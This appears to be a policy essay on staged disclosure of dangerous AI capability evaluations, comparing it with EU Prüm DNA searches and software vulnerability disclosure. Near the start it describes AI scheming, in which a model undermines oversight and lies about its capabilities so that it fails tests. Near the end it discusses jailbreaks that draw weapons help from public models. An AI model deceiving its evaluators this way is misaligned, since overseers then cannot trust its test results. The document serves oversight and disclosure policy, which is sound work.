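A yes-or-no signal also comes late, since nobody hears anything until a model reaches the threshold. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, propose a series of zones instead. They start with a dangerous ability and work backwards to the simpler skills it requires. Emptying a bank vault, for example, requires picking locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold a tool. A developer would rank the corresponding AI skills by how close they are to a red line and tell an AI security institute when tests first detected each one.

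Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight. The institute would hear about the simpler skill while there was still time to prepare for the harder one.

If a dangerous ability requires a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot have the ability, so "not yet in this zone" is strong reassurance. Having the skill proves much less. Anthropic treated success at a biological design task as an early sign of its higher weapons threshold, necessary but not sufficient for crossing it. Mythos Preview scored above three-quarters of the human participants, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold.

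The reassurance fails if there is another way to reach the same end. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages and notes that attackers have several routes through two of them, acquisition and delivery. A zone system that tested for only one route could miss a model that helped with another. Scheming poses a different problem, because one of the later skills on Pistillo and Stix's list is lying about capabilities. Once a model can do that, failing tests for the remaining skills is weak evidence that it lacks them.

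More zones also mean more tests and more false alarms. If a model has none of six skills and each test has a 10 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47 percent, assuming the errors are independent. The order of the skills provides a partial check, because if a model passes a later test but fails an earlier one, one of the two tests is probably faulty.

The main drawback is the extra detail. Anyone with the zone definitions can tell from "zone four of six" which parts of a task the model can handle and which an attacker would have to solve some other way. A rival could follow the developer's progress through a series of such notices. Pistillo and Stix limit this risk by sending the notices only to the institutes. A coarser scale would also reveal less. The scale for cyber abilities in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has three levels: carrying out multi-step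 attacks with assistance, finding vulnerabilities alone, and breaking into well-defended systems alone from start to finish.

### What people infer from silence

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it but cannot lie about it. Their argument can be applied to five AI companies whose models have danger levels from 1 to 5, one at each level. Outsiders know the range but not which model is which. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume that each model has the average danger, 3. The companies at 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they disclose. The average among the silent companies is now 4, so the company at 3 discloses. That raises the average to 4.5, so the company at 4 discloses. The last company can stay silent, but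 everyone now knows that its model is a 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

Inferring danger from a company's silence depends on conditions that AI companies only partly meet. Outsiders must know that the company has a result, but a silent company may not have finished testing. Disclosure must do the company little harm, but an AI company may want to hide its progress from rivals. Outsiders must also be able to check the claim, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. Silence is therefore still evidence of danger, but weaker evidence, because some companies with harmless models will also stay silent.

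Suppose that 10 percent of models cross a threshold, that companies announce 80 percent of their negative results, and that they never announce a positive one. Of 1,000 models, 100 cross, and companies say nothing about them. Of the 900 that do not cross, companies announce 720 and say nothing about 180. So 280 models go unmentioned, and 100 of those, or 36 percent, have crossed. If companies announced 95 percent of their negative results, the figure would be 69 percent. The more reliably companies announce negative results, the more likely it is that an unmentioned model has crossed.

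This is a problem for any protocol that sends the first-stage signal to only a few recipients. The company might tell an AI security institute in confidence that its model has crossed the threshold, but if it normally publishes its negative results, the public can infer the crossing when no such result appears. Deleting a sentence can have the same effect. Anthropic had told investors in an earlier filing that it had not designated any current model as exceeding its AI research threshold. It removed that line in its 10 November filing, where it also announced that it had met the threshold. If it had only removed the line, anyone comparing the two filings would have suspected that the threshold had been met.

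Intelligence agencies deal with this by refusing to confirm or deny. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine and then would not discuss. The reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is no secret. If the agency denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, every refusal would confirm the rumour. In the worked case, if companies announced nothing, the chance that a silent company had crossed the threshold would fall back to 10 percent.

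AI companies would find this hard to copy. An agency can impose the rule on its own staff, but every AI company with a harmless result has a commercial reason to announce it, and the first to do so would start the unravelling again. If a company had published negative results for years, people would notice if it switched to "no comment" when it got a positive one. The policy would also deprive the public of warnings and reassurance.

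### Reporting both outcomes on a schedule

Companies could instead report on fixed dates whatever the result. An entry might read:

> As of 1 March, we cannot rule out that Model B has crossed the biology threshold (version 3). It has not crossed the cyber threshold (version 2) after 400 hours of testing. We have not tested it against the AI research threshold (version 2).

The company must give an answer for every model and every threshold, so leaving one out is a visible breach of the rules rather than an ambiguous silence. "Not tested" has to be one of the permitted answers, or a company could avoid bad news by putting off the test and reporting nothing. Fixed dates also stop outsiders from inferring anything from a report's timing.

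Anthropic already does part of this. Its policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company that reported only at launch could have waited longer to disclose that model.

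But the flexible interval would let a company with bad news wait three months longer than one with good news. The policy also requires reports to cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic is using it internally and judges that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. So a model that was unusually dangerous only in biology, like the one in the invented case, could stay out of the reports until its release.

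A schedule also delays warnings. With reports every three months, a new finding would go unreported for about six weeks on average and three months at worst. The company could tell an AI security institute immediately and in confidence, and leave the public dates unchanged. An extra public report would arrive sooner, but if companies published extra reports only when something was wrong, people would assume a threshold had been crossed before reading the report.

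## Hit/no-hit exchange between police forces

Hit/no-hit exchange is a search of another party's database that returns only whether there is a match. When police in one EU country search another's DNA database, software answers every search with "match" or "no match", and no official decides whether to share the result. The searching country learns a name only if it makes a separate request. This leaves the holder of the information less discretion than a company that reports its test results on a schedule, because the company still writes the report itself. Hit/no-hit exchange closely resembles two-stage disclosure, and police have used it since 2007, long enough to show where such a system struggles.

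### How a DNA search works

The system takes its name from Prüm, the German town where seven countries agreed in 2005 to open their DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records to one another. The EU made parts of that agreement binding on all its members in 2008, according to *Cross-Border Exchange and Comparison of Forensic DNA Data* (Toom, 2018), a study for the European Parliament. Council Decision 2008/615/JHA requires countries to grant each other access to their databases, and Council Decision 2008/616/JHA sets the technical rules. There is no central EU database; countries search what the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)784* (2021) calls "de-personalised sub-sets" of each other's national ones.

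A DNA profile is far smaller than a genome. A laboratory looks at a few places on the DNA, or loci, where people tend to differ, and records two values at each. A profile of ten loci is therefore a list of 20 numbers, which software can compare with millions of others. The procedure, much of which van der Beek (2011), in *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe*, describes from experience as custodian of the Dutch database, runs as follows:

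1. Each country copies the profiles it is willing to exchange into a separate Prüm database. It leaves out mixtures of several people's DNA and crime-scene profiles that have already matched a person.
2. Its software encrypts a profile and sends it to another country over a secure network, with a reference number but no name.
3. Software in the other country compares the profile with the Prüm database there and sends back the result, which both countries can see.
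4. A specialist in the searching country decides whether a hit is reliable and worth pursuing.
5. Police or prosecutors ask for the name and the facts of the case. The other country decides what to release under its own law.

The 2008 Decisions automated the search. They left the last step to national law and older agreements on legal assistance.

A hit requires at least six loci to agree in full. The software also reports near matches, in which six or more loci agree and one value differs, because a laboratory may have misread or mistyped a number.

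Toom gives an example from 2015, when Austrian police found a killer's DNA after the murder of an elderly couple in Vienna. The profile matched nobody in the Austrian database but matched someone in the Dutch one. Austria then obtained a name, and German police arrested the man a few months later. He admitted to another murder, in Sweden.

Most searches happen because countries routinely exchange profiles, not because a detective requests one. When two countries connect, they first send each other all their unidentified crime-scene profiles. After that, the Netherlands prefers to exchange every new profile, whether from a crime scene or a person.

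### Chance matches

A match at six loci is strong evidence if police already suspect the person for other reasons, but much weaker if it comes from searching a large database, because each extra comparison could produce a match by coincidence. The expected number of false matches is the number of profiles sent, times the number in the database, times the chance that two unrelated profiles match.

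Suppose a country sends 10,000 crime-scene profiles to a database of 5 million people. That makes 50 billion comparisons. If two unrelated profiles have a one in 100 million chance of matching, the search will produce about 500 false hits. The share of hits that are correct then depends on how many of the real culprits are in the database. It is about two-thirds if the database contains 1,000 of them, but only one-sixth if it contains 100.

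These numbers are invented, but a real search had a similar error rate. In 2007, before the two countries had a direct connection, the Dutch authorities posted a disk with 2,159 crime-scene profiles to the UK. It took a year to reach the right people. The custodian of the database for England and Wales then compared the profiles with almost 4 million others and found 45 potential matches, but further testing ruled out all but five. That is 40 false matches in about 8.6 billion comparisons, or roughly one in 200 million.

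When the UK was considering whether to join Prüm, *Statistical Study* (Tully and Pope, 2014) estimated what would happen if the UK sent its unmatched crime-scene profiles to 12 other countries. The middle column below adds up the estimates for each country. The last column comes from French and Dutch experience.

| Loci that agree | False matches expected | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|
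| 6 | 873 | 26–38% |
| 7 | 81 | 82–94% |
| 8 or more | 4 | About 98% or more |

Tully and Pope checked their method against past exchanges. It predicted 259 false matches between French crime-scene profiles and the German database and 57 with the Dutch database; the actual numbers were 211 and 51. They also expected about 14,000 real matches from the UK's first exchange, assuming that crime crosses British borders much as it crosses Dutch ones. On these estimates, most hits would be real, and the false ones would be concentrated among six-locus matches.

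Laboratories can often settle a doubtful match by testing more loci, if enough of the sample remains. Tully and Pope recommended that the UK normally require ten matching loci before releasing anyone's personal details, and consider accepting eight for very serious crimes. A country can therefore search with a low standard of evidence, so that it misses few true matches, and apply a higher one before it releases a name.

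Toom reports that some countries have requested or released personal information on six- or seven-locus matches without thorough checks, and that police have arrested people who turned out to be innocent.

Near matches were even less reliable. By July 2011, Dutch searches had produced 3,676 hits with six matching loci and one mismatch, more than a third of all Dutch matches. Only one proved to be real. Van der Beek traces the problem mainly to more than 600,000 German profiles that had only seven loci in common with most Dutch ones. His laboratory ignored such hits except in more serious cases. It could not get the rule changed because the EU had frozen the matching rules until every member was connected. All members were supposed to be connected in 2011, but in April 2018 Croatia, Ireland, Italy and the UK were still not exchanging DNA data.

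### What happens after a hit

The Netherlands recorded 10,286 hits between 2008 and the end of 2016. The 3,876 hits that linked a Dutch crime scene to a person in a foreign database were the most useful to Dutch investigators. The others linked two crime scenes or two records of a person, or linked a foreign crime scene to someone in the Dutch database.

Far fewer hits led to a prosecution. Toom found only one study that followed hits to court, in which Taverne and Broeders traced the Dutch matches from 2010.

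| Stage | Matches | Share of useful matches |
|---|---|---|
| All matches | 2,020 | |
| Dutch crime scene matched to a person abroad | 568 | 100% |
| Request for legal assistance | 138 | 24% |
| Foreign information passed to Dutch police | 86 | 15% |
| Contributed to a prosecution | 37 | 7% |

The largest loss came before the Dutch had asked the other country for anything. Three-quarters of the useful matches never led to a request.

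Some of this loss was sensible. Matches can be duplicates or coincidences, and the DNA at a crime scene may belong to a victim, an investigator or a passer-by. The case may be closed or too minor to justify the work. Some authorities will not use a match, even for a serious crime, if a country should have deleted the profile after clearing the person. The Dutch figures may also be unusually low, because Dutch prosecutors handle the follow-up, whereas most other EU countries leave it to the police, who tend to apply looser criteria. But an official who oversaw Prüm told Toom that follow-up was the system's big problem, and the European Commission had written in 2012 that "without a proper follow-up, 'hits' have hardly any meaning for investigators".

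Nobody knows how much has improved since, because governments mostly count hits. The Council of the EU's *Prüm Decisions*, a note on the DNA figures for 2023, still used a reporting model from 2011 because countries had not agreed on how to count only the matches that someone followed up. Hit counts also help to promote the exchange. In a pilot, the UK sent close to 2,500 profiles to four countries and got 118 hits. The UK government's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* took this as a strong sign that routine exchange would help the police. It also cited verified hits in serious cases, including five rapes, which are better evidence.

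### What the 2024 regulation changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) keeps the two stages but adds requirements between them. If the searching country decides to confirm a match after a hit, at least one qualified member of staff must review it by hand. The searching country must also describe the facts of the case and the offence so that the other country can judge whether the request is proportionate.

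Once both conditions are met, the other country has 48 hours to return the core data. For a known person, this includes the name, date of birth, nationality, the offence for which police took the sample, and the authority in charge of the case. A human has to approve the release. The deadline does not apply where national law requires a judge's permission first. Other rules cover anything beyond the core data.

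A central router will replace the direct links between countries. Each country will need one connection for DNA, fingerprints and facial images together, instead of at least 26 for each type of data. The router will also allow counts of confirmed matches that did and did not lead to an exchange of core data, which should fill part of the gap in the statistics.

The regulation has been in force since April 2024, but the 48-hour rule depends on the router. eu-LISA, the EU agency building the router, expects it to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Countries then have a year before they must use it, and the Commission can extend this by up to another year. For now, national law governs follow-up, and on this timetable some countries might not be bound by the 48-hour rule until 2029.

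Under Prüm II, the time limit for answering starts only after someone has confirmed the match and described the case. The rules should make answers faster, but they do not oblige anyone to ask, and the Dutch lost most of their useful matches at that step. A quicker and simpler procedure may persuade investigators to pursue more hits, but there is no evidence on this yet.

### A query version for AI tests

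Governments could try something similar with dangerous capability evaluations. Suppose the company in the invented case has told only its own government that its model crossed a biology threshold. A neighbouring government could ask whether any model tested in that country since 1 January had crossed that threshold. It would get a yes or no without learning which model was involved or what the testers had found, and could then ask for details.

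The table shows how the parts of a Prüm II search might translate.

| Part of the exchange | DNA search | AI query |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A DNA profile, with a date and request number | A named threshold and its version, with a date and request number |
| Automatic reply | Match or no match, a reference number and any matching profile | Yes, no, cannot rule out or not tested, a reference number and the number of models tested |
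| Before the second request | A specialist confirms the match, and the asker describes the offence | A second team confirms the result, and the asker explains why it needs the details |
| Core data | Name, date of birth, offence and authority in charge | Developer, model, type of user tested, state of safeguards and a contact |
| Further details under separate rules | The rest of the case file | Test items, transcripts and elicitation methods |

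The main attraction is that "no" becomes a routine answer, which leaves no silence for outsiders to interpret.

Police with an unsolved crime have an obvious reason to ask, whereas a health ministry may not know that a company has run a test, so under most arrangements the company has to volunteer that information. A standing query would reduce this problem. The ministry would register its question once, and the other government would have to answer it again whenever its AI security institute finished testing a model. The Dutch practice of exchanging every new profile works in much the same way.

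An AI equivalent of the DNA profile would be harder to create. Laboratories in two countries can measure the same loci and expect the same numbers, but AI companies have no common tests or thresholds. A query would therefore have to specify a fixed test procedure. For example, a government could ask whether any model had completed the TLO cyber test within 100 million tokens. Governments would need to agree on a short list of such questions and update it as models improve. The Dutch experience with near matches suggests that they should not settle the rules before everyone has joined.

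A police analyst can also check a hit, because the reply includes the matching profile. An official who receives "yes" to an AI query has nothing to check it against and has to trust the other government, which may in turn be trusting the company.

How much a "no" rules out depends on how much was checked. When Toom wrote, the database for England and Wales held profiles for about 9 percent of the population, the Dutch one 1.6 percent and the Portuguese one 0.02 percent, so "no match" from Portugal ruled out very little. Similarly, a "no" from a government that has tested two models means less than a "no" from one that has tested 20, so the reply in the table includes the number of models tested. The reply still would not cover a model that a company had kept from its government.

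Identities are also harder to conceal when there are few candidates. The connected Prüm databases held about 6 million profiles of known people in 2016, so the searching country cannot identify a person from a hit alone. But if only one company in a country trains models near the threshold, the asker can tell which company a "yes" refers to. Governments could send their answers through a shared body that reported only whether any member had said yes. This would better conceal the company's identity, but the asker would not know where to send the second request unless the body forwarded it.

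An asker that can choose its own thresholds could learn much more than a yes or no. If a test is scored from 0 to 100, seven questions that each halve the remaining range are enough to find a model's score to within about a point. A fixed list of thresholds would prevent this. The Prüm rules have a partial equivalent, since they allow countries to search only for individual cases.

Police get hundreds of false hits from a tiny error rate because they make billions of comparisons. An institute that tests 20 models against five thresholds runs only 100 tests, but AI tests are much less reliable. If no model had crossed a threshold and each test had the 10 percent false positive rate assumed earlier, the institute would get about ten false alarms. It could follow Tully and Pope's approach by answering "cannot rule out" after the first positive result and releasing the developer's name only after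 a second team had confirmed the result with a different test.

The second stage would also need staff. A government that receives a "yes" needs someone who can judge the answer, write the request and read the reply, and the other government needs someone with the authority to release the details. The Netherlands had a specialist custodian and prosecutors for this work, and still asked for more information on only a quarter of its most useful matches. Governments that set up AI queries should therefore record follow-up requests and response times from the start, as well as the number of "yes" answers.

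## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Dutch investigators never followed up most of their useful DNA matches, and the Prüm rules did not require them to. People who report software flaws have also had trouble getting software companies to act, so they began setting deadlines.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details later. The finder may be a lone researcher, a security firm or an AI company. The finder sends the vendor (the company or group of volunteers that maintains the software) enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix. If other companies build the same code into their products, the vendor may tell them early so that they can prepare too. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps the details private for an agreed period, called an embargo.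 The embargo ends when the vendor releases the fix with a short public notice, and the finder often publishes a technical account then or a few weeks later. If a flaw affects many vendors, or a vendor does not reply, a coordinator can pass on messages and set dates. The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from 1988.

The finder of a software flaw tells the vendor everything at once, because the vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not understand. The public learns about it later, and traditionally does not know in the meantime that a flaw has been found. Police, by contrast, send the bare match first and the file later, to the same recipient.

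### Why finders set deadlines

A vendor pays to fix a flaw, but its customers would bear much of the cost of an attack. Those customers cannot complain while the flaw is secret, so the vendor has little reason to hurry. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) tells each vendor that the details become public 30 days after a fix, or at the deadline if there is no fix. For a flaw reported on 1 March, the details come out on 10 May if the vendor fixes it on 10 April, or on 30 May if the vendor does nothing.

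Some evidence suggests that the threat of publication leads vendors to patch sooner. Using data from CERT/CC and another vulnerability database, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, had a serious flaw that went unfixed for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of it in 2024. The security team worked by consensus, could not choose between several imperfect fixes, and repeatedly let the work stall. On 11 August 2026 outside researchers reported a working attack with the same cause, and PHP released fixes 71 days later. Proof that the flaw was exploitable probably did more to speed up the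 fix than any deadline. But in 2024 only the people who had to fix the problem knew about it, and no outsider was waiting for an answer. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is in the same position.

### Two systems with an early signal

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists before anyone has fixed it. Willis (2025) explained in the team's announcement that a fix often stalls between companies. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, but phone makers still have to put the new driver into their own updates. With early notice, phone makers know to start asking for the fix.

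The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, created a different early signal. Since 11 September 2026 the Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | Project Zero | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google reports a flaw to a vendor | A manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
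| First signal | Within about a week, to the public | Within 24 hours, to the authorities |
| Contents of the signal | Vendor, product, date of report and deadline | An early warning, with the countries where the product is on sale, if known |
| Next message | None | Within 72 hours, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any protective measures |
| Full details | Public 30 days after a fix, or at 90 days without one | A final report to the authorities within 14 days of a fix or workaround |

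Both systems begin with a short message, but the Act's reporting duty applies only once there has been an attack, so it is closer to incident reporting than to the disclosure of a test result. The Act also allows the first message to contain even less detail. In exceptional cases where spreading the details would itself be very risky, ENISA may at first learn little more than that a notification exists, which product it concerns and what kind of attack is involved.

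In 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter criticising the draft Act for requiring companies to tell governments about unfixed flaws. They feared that intelligence agencies would use the information or that hackers would steal it. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge whether they were right.

Project Zero has a longer record. Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency*, a public log for 2026, lists 46 reports whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November. Vendors missed the deadline for nine of them, or 20 percent. In Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025*, they missed it for 14 of 38 reports, or 37 percent, though most of those fixes came less than two weeks late. Vendors seem to have become faster, but Project Zero announced the flaws early in both years, so the comparison cannot show whether the early announcements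 helped.

The logs also contain little information on whether the policy achieved its main aim of getting fixes to users sooner. For 46 of the 57 reports closed in 2026, the date the first user's device received protection is "Unknown". The logs do not record whether anyone used the notices to find and attack a flaw.

Willis expected the notices to draw more attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers much, because they contain no technical details. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors. In the 2026 log, five of the six overdue flaws still unfixed are in Google's own Android and Pixel products,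 which is somewhat reassuring on that point.

### Leaks from trusted recipients

Microsoft shares details of flaws with selected security companies shortly before it publishes fixes, so that their products can start blocking attacks. In 2012 it expelled one of these partners, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Attack code for a Windows flaw had appeared online within days of the fix, and it seemed to draw on details that Microsoft had given its partners.

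A more serious case in 2025 is less clear. In May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. According to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which ran the contest, Microsoft notified partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July. It later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July and attributed attacks to three groups based in China. Hackers compromised more than 400 systems, including some at the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

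Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving some partners, including Chinese firms, sample attack code in advance; they would instead get a general written description when the fix came out. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, so a partner there could pass on a secret without breaking any local rule.

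The timing is suspicious, but none of this proves a leak, because attackers could have found the flaw themselves or stolen the details from somebody else. The first fixes were also incomplete, and much of the damage came later in July, when attackers bypassed them.

An embargo can fail even with carefully chosen recipients if there are enough of them. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten recipients and 63 percent with 100.

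### PHP2Shell

PHP's 2026 embargo included close to 100 companies. It covered two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The embargo held for most of the ten weeks that the team needed, but failed in the last few days.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif, a security firm, and OpenAI separately report the same underlying problem |
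| 16 October | Chainguard, another security firm, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start circulating online |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several sample exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions of PHP |
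| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases its own fixes, a day earlier than planned |
| 24–25 October | Researchers find evidence of successful attacks |

The public leak came from a forum user who did not know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post included the reference numbers, the affected versions, the kind of attack, a severity score and a release date. The score and the date did not match PHP's official notice. The post gave no instructions for an attack, so it was close to an unapproved first-stage signal. Amazon saw the first sample exploit about 11 hours after the reference numbers began to circulate. Some attackers may have started before the leak, though, since Amazon had recorded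 an attempt three days before the post.

In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gives three reasons for the company's early release: his team had found the flaw easily, much was already public, and other firms had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those firms had seen only people probing for a way in. Barnes sides with Adermann, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ended whenever this happened would never last. Lorenc had a point about urgency, but a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and other companies were still preparing their own fixes. An embargo needs a rule, agreed in advance, for what evidence ends it early and who decides.

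*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in response to the warning. The attacks that followed were limited. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes researchers who found 25 compromised servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. In late October, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the embargo had largely worked, but that luck had helped because the flaws were hard to exploit. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another flaw reopened the same line of attack a month after the release.

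### Finding the same flaw twice

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until somebody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 secret flaws and the attacks built on them, and calculated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used a larger set of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. The lower figure for stockpiled flaws is unsurprising, since people who stockpile flaws have reason to choose ones that others are unlikely to find.

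At the lower rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 percent. If AI tools made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance would be about 13 percent.

PHP2Shell suggests that AI could have a large effect. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported more ways to attack it 13 days later. Chainguard needed one night, an AI model and a basic prompt asking for serious flaws in PHP. One case cannot establish a new rate, and these teams were not a random sample. Calif, for example, was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. But attackers also focus on widely used software and can use similar models.

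Chainguard's search raises a doubt about Project Zero's policy, because a Project Zero notice also names the product. (Something similar happened in 2008 with a flaw in the internet's address system.) But Chainguard's hint came from one of the original researchers and pointed to something exceptional, whereas Project Zero lists flaws routinely, many of them in the same few products. In August 2026 alone, it reported more than 20 flaws in Apple's image-processing code, so an attacker would learn very little from one more entry.

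### Fixes that lag behind discovery

AI has also made it harder to keep up with repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its model Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often depend on volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May.

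The model found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, confirmed that 1,587 were real, and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and 75 of those (14 percent) had a patch. Anthropic had yet to report a further 827.

The 14 percent is low partly because many of the maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches released without a public notice. But a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The PHP team faced a similar load. Between July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 flaws and had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce.

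Maintainers with too many reports need longer embargoes, but faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten them, so no single embargo length can meet both needs. A finder could allow more time for minor flaws and focus its help on the few that an attacker would want most. It would first have to sort the flaws, however, and Anthropic's backlog was at the sorting stage.

Glasswing is also a real example of a company disclosing a dangerous ability in stages. Anthropic told the public early on that its model could find many serious software flaws, published totals and a few examples, and promised more detail once patches were widely in use. It also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had made them. The evidence was mostly software flaws, so it would become safer to share as maintainers fixed them, which is not true of plans for making a pathogen.

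### What would count as a fix

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the norms of software security to AI. Publishing a flaw helps most when defenders can find a solution and spread it easily. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of machines. If a discovery exploits human psychology or the physical world, there may be no patch, and attackers may gain more from publication than defenders do.

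For a dangerous capability in an AI model, several responses might count as a fix. The times below are rough.

| Response | Who has to act | Time needed | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | The developer | Days for a known weakness, months for a new system | Weaknesses nobody has reported, and any copy of the model outside the developer's control |
| Delayed release | The developer | None, if the model is still private | Theft, and similar models from rivals |
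| Hardened targets | Software maintainers, DNA suppliers, hospitals and others | Weeks for a software patch, years for a whole industry | Whoever is slowest |
| Vaccines | Scientists, manufacturers, regulators and health services | About 11 months for a Covid-19 vaccine to reach UK authorisation, and longer to distribute | People facing a different pathogen |

In the invented case, the company can delay its release the same afternoon. The delay protects people from this model, but a rival may be a few months behind. During those months, DNA suppliers could improve their screening and a health ministry could check its stocks, but nobody could be confident of developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine. A 90-day embargo would therefore give the company enough time to improve its safeguards, but it would be far too short for some people outside the company, such as vaccine developers.

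A software patch removes the flaw, whereas safeguards leave the capability in the model and are meant to block access to it. If someone steals the model, or the company publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the thief or user may be able to remove the safeguards, and the company cannot update those copies.

Deadlines are harder to enforce too. A vendor hurries because it believes the finder will publish. No responsible person would publish workable plans for a pathogen just because a company had missed a deadline, and the company would know that. An outside evaluator would therefore have to threaten to publish something safe. It could tell the company that if the problem is not fixed within 90 days, it will publish the date of its report, the general domain and the fact that the problem remains unfixed. Project Zero's early notices show that a finder can put pressure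 on a vendor without releasing technical details. The evaluator could also share the full evidence more widely once the deadline passes, for example by sending it to an AI security institute if the company has not already done so.

### Outsiders with nowhere to report

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder being able to reach someone who will act. Suppose an independent biologist discovers that asking in a certain way gets a public AI model to give detailed help with a weapon. Posting this jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) online would help attackers, and testing it further might break the company's terms of use.

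*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes to help researchers who find flaws in AI systems. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who followed those rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company. Sharing reports matters more for AI than for much ordinary software, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

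A year later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found few such channels. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks, through programmes that pay researchers for their findings. Researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that could bind them even after the company had fixed the problem. It was unclear whether they could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness. The companies also graded the severity of the findings themselves, even though they had an interest in low grades, and researchers could not see the criteria.

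Barton-Cooper tried to report a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He sent the company's safety address screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directed people to feedback buttons inside its products, which gave them no way to describe a method. Google thought a disclosure programme was the wrong tool because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

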